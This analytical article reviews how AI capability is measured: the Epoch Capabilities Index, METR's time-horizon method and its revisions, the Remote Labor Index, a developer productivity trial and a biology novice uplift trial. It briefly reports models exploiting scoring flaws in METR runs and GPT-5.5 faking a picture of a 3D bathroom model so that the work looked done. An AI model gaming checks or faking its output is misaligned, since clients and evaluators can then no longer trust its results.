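The spacing of the scale affects claims such as "1.9 times as fast" but not claims about which model is ahead. In the example, squaring made the second step only 14% larger than the first, so a mild distortion could not create a near-doubling by itself, though it could easily account for part of one.

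### Scores from different set-ups

Many of the index's scores come from leaderboards and developers, whose scaffolds often differ from model to model. Suppose a better scaffold raises a model's score on one benchmark from 60% to 70%. If the model had no other scores, its estimated capability would rise by 2 points if the benchmark's slope were 0.21, or by 5.5 if it were 0.08. The effect would be much smaller if the model had scores on ten benchmarks and only this one were raised, but such errors will not cancel out if scaffolds improve along with the models.

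Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI responds that its own runs and independent leaderboards include unflattering scores too, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. It also suspects that the makers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more than others do. If so, the true gap between open and closed models is wider than the index shows.

Faulty items cause a different error, because the formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If faulty items capped scores at 83.6%, as on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 would place even a perfect model only 8 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, because the index uses only the average score on each benchmark.

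Since the code and much of the data are public, outsiders can measure some of these effects. They could fit the index once to all the scores and once to only Epoch AI's own runs, then compare the two trends. A slower rise in the second trend would suggest that changing set-ups had inflated the first, although the second would cover fewer benchmarks and have wider intervals.

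## Measuring the same trend with new tasks: METR's time horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index lets readers compare two models, but a score of 150 has no meaning outside the index. METR, the evaluator that examined Anthropic's internal data, compares models with people instead. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since changed the tasks, the harness and the statistics, and outsiders have reanalysed its data.

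### From timed tasks to a horizon

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and until November 2026 none took more than 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and software scores the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can.

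METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.5. For about 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times from people, often because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate.

METR then gives the model a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six to eight times on each task in the main suite. Reviewers look for runs where the model exploited a scoring flaw instead of doing the work, and rescore those runs.

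The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR uses the same S-shaped logistic function σ as Epoch AI, but task length takes the place of estimated difficulty:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. METR fits h and β to each model's results, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

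The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p. The formula above means that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. Solving for t gives

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

In January 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. If β were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 320 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 32 minutes. With a β of 1 it would be 80 minutes.

| Task length | Chance of success if β = 0.6 | Chance of success if β = 1 |
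|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 73% | 84% |
| 320 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 34% | 25% |

In the original paper, 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

The formula also gives a 99% horizon, which is 9 seconds in the example with β = 0.6, but METR does not publish one. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, explains in a January note for METR (2026) that measuring it would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be calculated as zero.

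A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR calculates error bars by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve many times. The error bars span the middle 95% of the results. To calculate the doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon plotted against release date.

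### A larger suite in January 2026

By late 2025 the best models could do most of the tasks, and only 14 of the 170 took people eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, of which 31 took eight hours or more. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. METR also replaced its own harness, Vivaria, with Inspect.

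METR estimated new horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold. These are some of the changes, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
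| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most new estimates fell inside the old 95% intervals. An exception was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose old interval ran from 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

The changes also made the trend steeper, because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite, or 5.7 doublings. On the new suite it grew 91-fold, or 6.5 doublings. Fitting a line to all the leading models gives these doubling times:

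| Models released | Old suite | New suite | Growth per year, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold and 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold and 17-fold |

The close agreement since 2019 is partly due to shared data, because the new trend line reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For the period since 2023, which is a better test, the new estimate of the doubling time is a fifth shorter than the old one.

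The revision is only a partial replication. The same organisation did the work, and 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite, about 100 of them unchanged. METR points out that its intervals describe how much the results might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Results are more likely to fall within those intervals when most of the tasks are the same. Growth was still exponential after the revision, but a one-fifth change in doubling time is large for two suites with so much in common. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

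### Tasks, harness and chance

METR had changed the tasks and the harness at the same time, so it ran further tests to find out how much each had contributed. It ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses, and three of those models on the new tasks with both. The three models with all four results had these horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
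|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, changing the tasks had a larger effect than changing the harness. Switching to the new tasks raised its horizon by 23% under Vivaria and 53% under Inspect. Switching only the harness, from Vivaria to Inspect, lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. The two changes had about equal effects for GPT-4o, and neither had much effect for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR concludes that the harness explains a fairly small share of the overall revision, which is reasonable for the newer models but less certain for the older ones.

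The choice of harness probably did affect GPT-4o's and o3's scores on the old tasks. When METR compared the two harnesses task by task, both models scored significantly higher under Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold and prompts suited them better. The other three models showed no significant difference. Only three individual tasks showed a significant difference between harnesses, fewer than chance would normally produce in 170 tests at the 5% level.

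Chance can still change a model's measured horizon substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, a 34% increase, although its task scores did not differ significantly. There are so few long tasks that success or failure on a handful of them has a large effect on the horizon.

### The March correction and the limits of the suite

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The software had been subtracting a penalty based on β² from the measure of fit, which made every curve slightly too shallow. In a later note, METR reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 14.5 hours before the correction and about 12 hours after. The January figures above predate the correction.

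A small change in the curve's steepness, β, matters most for the strongest models because the suite has few tasks near their limit. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks. If β is 1, its 50% horizon is 9.3 hours. If β is 0.6, the curve falls more slowly and the horizon is 16.4 hours. Only results on tasks longer than four hours can show which curve is right.

According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* says that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated.

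METR tested how other reasonable choices in the analysis would affect the result. In one test, it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on tasks under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model sometimes fails very easy tasks. Such failures are extremely unlikely under the logistic curve, so the software fits a shallower curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. Across a range of alternative curves, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The curves that best predicted results on unseen task families used the same steepness for all models.

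Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it reduced Opus 4.6's by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 had done especially well on RE-Bench, a public set of machine learning research problems, scoring 100% on one where Opus 4.5 had scored zero. The large drop is more likely to come from a few tasks suiting the model than from contamination. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar problems elsewhere.

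The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured times. In noisy data, the longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, which would inflate the strongest models' time horizons.

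To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, METR added more noise, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to a suite without noise. This rough method suggests that correcting for the noise could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%. Correcting for the noise and using only private tasks gives 5 hours 20 minutes, which is less than half the headline figure and barely inside the published interval.

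When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added no more models until November.

### What outsiders could reproduce

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its runs, but keeps about 85% of the tasks private. Outsiders can therefore reproduce the chart and test other statistical methods, but they can't run the full suite on a new model.

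The small number of tasks also makes individual results easy to skew. In 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks fell in that range. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that the topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, even by accident. A commenter replied that the exponential trend rests on six years of models and on other datasets. Both points hold, since a few tasks moved Opus 4.6's horizon by hours, but training on 14 tasks could do little to change a trend that begins with models whose horizons were measured in seconds.

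In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested METR's assumption that tasks get harder for AI at a constant rate as the logarithm of human time increases. They used METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Their curve relating difficulty to human time can bend, so that difficulty rises quickly over some lengths and slowly over others, and its shape is the same for all the models. They also tried a version based on item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty from the models' results.

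They found that task difficulty barely changes between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, but that METR's assumption works well outside that range. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. This mainly affects models of the GPT-4 era. Some of their horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals, while the strongest models' curves hardly changed.

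Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile by fitting the curves without some task families and predicting the results on those families. Their methods predicted more accurately than METR's on all 12 measures they used, though most of the gain came from the models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they put the models' estimated abilities on METR's scale without converting them to human time, their values were almost identical to METR's (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is therefore a good guide to relative ability even where the number of minutes is doubtful.

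Their analysis also shows that running the same tasks again does little to narrow the error bars, so METR needed more tasks. If every run were independent, METR's curve would predict that a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. They actually did so 83% of the time.

The 80% horizons are less well supported than the 50% ones. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too long because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR's own alternative fits, by contrast, raise recent 80% horizons by up to 100%. Moss's correction would shift forecasts of when models reach a given level by at most about a year, because it lowers every model's horizon by a similar proportion.

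### Why the doubling time is sturdier

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human completion times. METR treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores failed attempts. But if someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task may take longer than that. Accounting for failures raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. Kwa says METR left failures out because people often failed for unrelated reasons, so the true correction may be smaller.

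Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the models' intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Suppose the best horizon grew from 15 minutes to 8 hours in 30 months. That is a 32-fold increase, or five doublings of six months each. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, the horizon grew from 30 minutes to 16 hours, which is still five doublings of six months each.

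An error that affects only the long tasks would change the trend. If the 15-minute tasks were timed correctly but the 8-hour ones really took 16 hours, the time horizon would have doubled six times, once every five months. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to faster people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data and has asked METR to supply it. The experts' estimates create a similar risk. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that, because most long tasks have only estimated times, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

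### Clean tasks and messy work

The main criticism of the time horizon is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of a particular company or project, and have answers that software can score. Real projects often have vague goals and depend on other people. In the original paper, models did much worse on the "messier" tasks in the suite. METR later found that models also did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

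METR largely accepts this. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, not to what someone who already knows the project could do. It also warns that a model with a horizon of several hours cannot take over every job shorter than that. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more, and people still have to check the results and repair the failures. To learn how much time AI saves, researchers have to watch people use it, as METR did in a trial with software developers.

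Kwa argues that the trend matters more than any one model's horizon. If messy work always cut horizons to a tenth of the published figures, the doubling time would stay the same. But if models improve faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones, the measured doubling time will be shorter than the one for real work. This is quite possible, because developers can train models on any task that software can score. Kwa says avoiding this bias completely would require METR to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard.

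Measurements in other fields address only part of the objection. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, where answers are also easy to check, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. On tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. If those horizons also double every four months, models are about two years behind on such work.

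The time people take to complete a task is sometimes a poor predictor of whether models will succeed at it. OpenAI found no link between the price of freelance programming jobs and its models' success on them, although better-paid jobs should take longer. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues (2026) that found only a weak relationship between human completion time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon on such tasks would not describe a model's abilities well, even if METR could measure it precisely.

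### Longer tasks and tests of judgment

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. After METR measured Opus 4.6 in February, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours, but doubted that her colleagues could build enough tasks to measure a horizon that long.

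Cost is only one obstacle. METR counts a task as long only if it cannot easily be split into independent pieces, so a set of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task. Cotra thinks many projects that take months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks. If so, a model with an 80-hour horizon might be able to work on far larger projects by dividing them up, though she expects some would still need a worker who understands the whole project. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may rise faster or slower for tasks longer than those in the suite, so it is risky to extend a straight line from the existing data to longer tasks.

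METR published its new measurements on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment and colleagues). The suite now includes tasks that are estimated to take humans far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is well above Cotra's January prediction and well below her revised one.

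A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth a year. The original figure of seven months included the slower years before 2023, so comparing the two overstates any recent acceleration. The new figure is about 110 days, which is between the January suite's 131 days for models since 2023 and its 89 days for models since 2024. The update therefore supports continued rapid growth on tasks that software can check, but it does not by itself show that the pace has increased since January.

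METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said researchers need to do much more of this work.

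These tests are closer to the work that critics say the original suite leaves out. They are harder to repeat, because another group of researchers might disagree about which evaluation designs are useful. METR could make its verdicts easier to check by publishing the designs with each reviewer's marks, and by including some designs written by people without telling the reviewers which ones.

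## Findings overtaken by newer models: the Remote Labor Index and two trials with people

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as modelling a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan, and people judge whether a paying client would accept each result. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Just over a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

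### How people grade the projects

The benchmark's makers work at CAIS and at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, paying $41 on average for a sample of past work. The final set has 240 projects from 23 kinds of work. Each contains the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. The makers publish ten projects and keep the other 230 private.

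Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief equally well. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every point and still look unprofessional.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree almost as often (0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2%), because both would reject nearly everything. The team rechecked all the work that passed, which guards against undeserved passes but not undeserved failures.

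The best agent in the first round, Manus, completed six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, GPT-5 four, ChatGPT agent three and Gemini 2.5 Pro two, so their order means little. The six projects Manus completed were cheaper than average. Clients had paid $1,720 for them, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work and missing parts in 35.7%. Some videos lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

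### What changed between the runs

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that three newer models had done much better by July 2026. Later scores come from Anthropic and from a leaderboard run by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm.

| Model | Score | Projects completed, out of 240 | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika and colleagues |
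| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Scale Labs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Scale Labs |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 | Anthropic |

Fable 5's initial score of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the run. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the score would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all 22 missing projects. The final figure implies that the model passed three of them.

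For the July results, Scale's staff still ran the human grading, but the agents' set-up was very different. In 2025 most models had used a scaffold from Scale or the open-source OpenHands. In 2026 the models ran in their developers' own coding scaffolds, on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, for up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the project reached its spending limit. The limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which cost more to run.

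The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and a better set-up. The July chart shows older models with their original scores, so it cannot separate the two effects. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the new set-up would separate them. In the original paper, GPT-5 completed four projects with one scaffold and two with another, which gives some idea of how much the set-up can matter.

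A change of graders could have distorted the trend even more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on four earlier models, which human evaluators had passed 3.3% of the time. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 17.9% of the time and Opus 4.8 18.8% of the time, while human evaluators passed them 6.3% and 8.3% of the time. Switching to this judge would have shown a nearly sixfold improvement from the earlier models to Opus 4.8, instead of the 2.5-fold improvement that human evaluators found. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D bathroom model. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself, and AI judges still operate 3D software poorly. The judge did rank the language models in nearly the right order.

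Fable 5.2's 41.3% is less clearly comparable. Anthropic's announcement gives about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in line with Scale's human grading. That suggests Anthropic used the same standard, unless it copied those two scores from the leaderboard. Chance is a minor concern, because the 95% interval is about 35% to 48% for Fable 5.2's score on 240 projects and about 1% to 5% for Manus's score.

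### Which conclusions lapsed

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AI agents performed "near the floor" and were far from able to handle the varied demands of remote work. The best models no longer perform near the floor, and the second claim is now doubtful, at least for projects like those in the benchmark. Their narrower conclusion that agents fail most of the projects was still true in November 2026, when the best model failed nearly 59%.

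Other findings have held up better. The 2025 paper reported that agents often failed because they could not check their own work and fix mistakes, and the 2026 team found that adding a critic improved results. The paper also said that automated systems could not grade this work, and the 2026 test of an AI judge confirmed this. As the paper warned, the benchmark leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, so even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all remote work.

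Some retellings left out the finding's date and limits. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* states in its subtitle that "today's AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". Someone reading that page in late 2026 will take "today" to mean 2026, and may not realise that the 97% refers to 240 selected projects.

The new results also limit how widely METR's time horizon applies. Models were no less likely to succeed on projects that took professionals longer. Current models finished some digital art and programming jobs in minutes, though the same jobs take people hours, but failed at some that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided not to calculate time horizons from the benchmark.

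### METR's trial with software developers

Re-running the Remote Labor Index on a new model takes a large but manageable amount of grading. At the original average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation, three evaluations of each of the 240 projects take about 137 hours. Repeating a trial that measures how much AI helps people takes far longer, because the participants have to do the work again too.

METR's 2025 trial followed 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

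METR published this in July 2025, about five months after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven months later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said that new data suggested newer models speed developers up materially. It also gave two reasons for calling the trial's method "now unreliable".

First, some developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, five take one hour and the other five still take two, so AI saves 25% of the time. If the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers see a saving of only 14% on the remaining seven. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its raw data showed.

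The other problem is that many developers now run several AI agents at once. Suppose two tasks would take two hours each by hand, and a developer gives them to two agents that work at the same time and both finish in three hours. The developer has finished both tasks in three hours instead of four, but measuring the time per task would show a slowdown because each took 50% longer. METR is changing the design and looking at alternatives, such as analysing transcripts of developers' sessions with coding agents.

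The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about current tools. It remains good evidence that early-2025 tools slowed these particular developers down, although 16 people is a small sample. The gap between how fast developers believed they worked and their measured speed is probably the most durable finding. It is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them, even now that the tools are better.

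### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

AI models had outscored experts on biology benchmarks, which raised concerns that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

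The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless test virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it to about 2.6 times what it was without AI.

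So few people finished that the trial was much less sensitive than planned. The researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 6.6% of people succeeded without AI. Doubling the odds of success would have raised that rate to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The lack of a significant difference was therefore weak evidence that AI gave no benefit, even for the models tested.

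Other measures hint at a modest benefit. Among participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

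Participants did most of the work with models that were about eight months old or older when the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. They had GPT-5 only for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Newer models may give better help, and people may have become better at asking for it. Still, the trial is solid evidence that models with high benchmark scores in mid-2025 did not greatly improve novices' performance in a laboratory.

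The trial's comparison group results will go out of date more slowly than its AI group results, because they do not depend on any model. Five of the 76 novices who had only the internet completed the core tasks. Researchers planning another trial can use that result to choose a sample size or easier tasks, but they would still need a new comparison group because their participants and laboratory would differ. Repeating the trial at the same size would also take a lot of participants' time. In the original trial, they attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in all.

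### How old the models are when results appear

The delay between testing and publication varied widely among these three studies.

| Study | Models tested | Published | Age of those models at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Newest: Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | October 2025 | About 1 month |
| Developer trial | Main models: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet (newest February 2025) | July 2025 | 5 months or more |
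| Novice trial | Models available from the start (by June 2025) | February 2026 | About 8 months or more |

An eight-month delay matters a great deal at the current pace. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, it rises by about 9 points in eight months, nearly half the gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

In medicine, Wolfrath and colleagues' count of model names gives a rough measure of the delay. The last version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in October 2024 and withdrawn about a year later. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet were published after its withdrawal, so they described a model at least a year old. This is a minimum for one model, and the count does not give the typical delay across the field.

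Peer review can account for much of the wait before publication. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) went to a journal in August 2025 and was still being revised in June 2026. A ranking of the best models from August 2025 would have been out of date before it appeared, though guidelines can stay useful through ten months of revision.

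### Whether "can" outlasts "cannot"

One success that holds up is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that models cannot do it requires ruling out every model and set-up, including untried ones. Claims of inability should therefore become outdated sooner, and two of the claims here did. The Remote Labor Index's finding that performance was "near the floor" held for less than nine months, and METR's own data cast doubt on the slowdown after seven. The novice trial has no comparable follow-up. These cases are too few to give a typical lifespan, and findings that newer models overturn attract more attention than findings that last.

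A claim that a model can do something does not hold if the success was not real, as with GPT-4's 84% on prime numbers. GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture could also have passed as competent 3D design. Even a real success shows only what one model can do. A later generation may do worse, or the company may retire the model before anyone repeats the test. Claims that compare AI with something else, such as "the best agent" or "faster than a professional using current tools", can also become false when what it is compared with improves.

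A claim that a model can't do something stays accurate for longer if it includes the model, the set-up and the date. "Manus completed six of 240 projects in October 2025" is still true. The claim must include the set-up because GPT-5's score doubled with a different scaffold. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, is a good example (METR, 2026). METR considers it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research and development, but says that it is uncertain, dates its observations to 23 September and identifies the snapshot it tested. Similarly, Hong of Epoch AI found that none of six named models met the organisation's standard for employees in November 2026. Neither result justifies a prediction about the models of 2027.

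### Reporting that helps later readers

The 22 researchers behind the software engineering guidelines sort their advice into requirements and recommendations under eight headings. They ask researchers to:

1. declare how they used language models;
2. report model versions, settings and any customisation;
3. document the prompts and the rest of the system;
4. report logs of the models' sessions;
5. use suitable baselines, benchmarks and measures;
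6. include an open model as a baseline;
7. check models' output against human judgement;
8. explain the study's limitations and what they did about them.

A review that Baltes and colleagues cite shows the need for guidelines. It found at least one problem specific to language models in each of 72 papers on security and software engineering, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of these problems. But nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines makes studies easier to repeat. The guidelines are based on expert agreement and on examples chosen to illustrate them.

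Stating the exact model version takes almost no effort, but it helps readers only if it appears with the claim. A version number in the methods section would not have prevented the claim that "today's AI agents fail". Both trials with people put the period in their titles ("early-2025" and "mid-2025"), which makes them harder to misquote. Anyone repeating the work still needs the model snapshots and dates. Hong and colleagues list the model families and the dates GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 became available. Because participants could switch freely between models, the result still applies to a changing mixture of models.

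Released materials let others continue a study after its authors have moved on. The Remote Labor Index released the code for its grading website and the ten sample projects. Outsiders can use these to build a similar test, but only the index's makers can extend the original series, and developers have to ask Scale to evaluate a new model.

An open-weight baseline would have addressed the biggest weakness in the Remote Labor Index's trend. All six agents in the first round were commercial systems. If the makers had also tested an open-weight model in the 2025 set-up and run the same weights again in July 2026, a rise from 2% to 5%, for example, would have shown that the new scaffolds, budgets and critic added about 3 points to that model's score. Stronger models might gain more or less from the same changes, but even one such comparison would help. The novice trial could not have used an open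 model this way, because the AI group used only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and adding another group would have required about 75 more people.

Planned re-runs did the most to keep the Remote Labor Index useful, but they are not among the eight headings. Its makers add results for major model releases, so a reader who finds the 2.5% can also find the later results. For a trial with people, a full repeat every few months is unrealistic. Researchers could instead state in the original paper which result would make them repeat the trial, such as newer models completing more of its steps correctly on paper, and set aside money for a smaller follow-up. METR's experience suggests planning that follow-up early, while enough people are still willing to work without AI.
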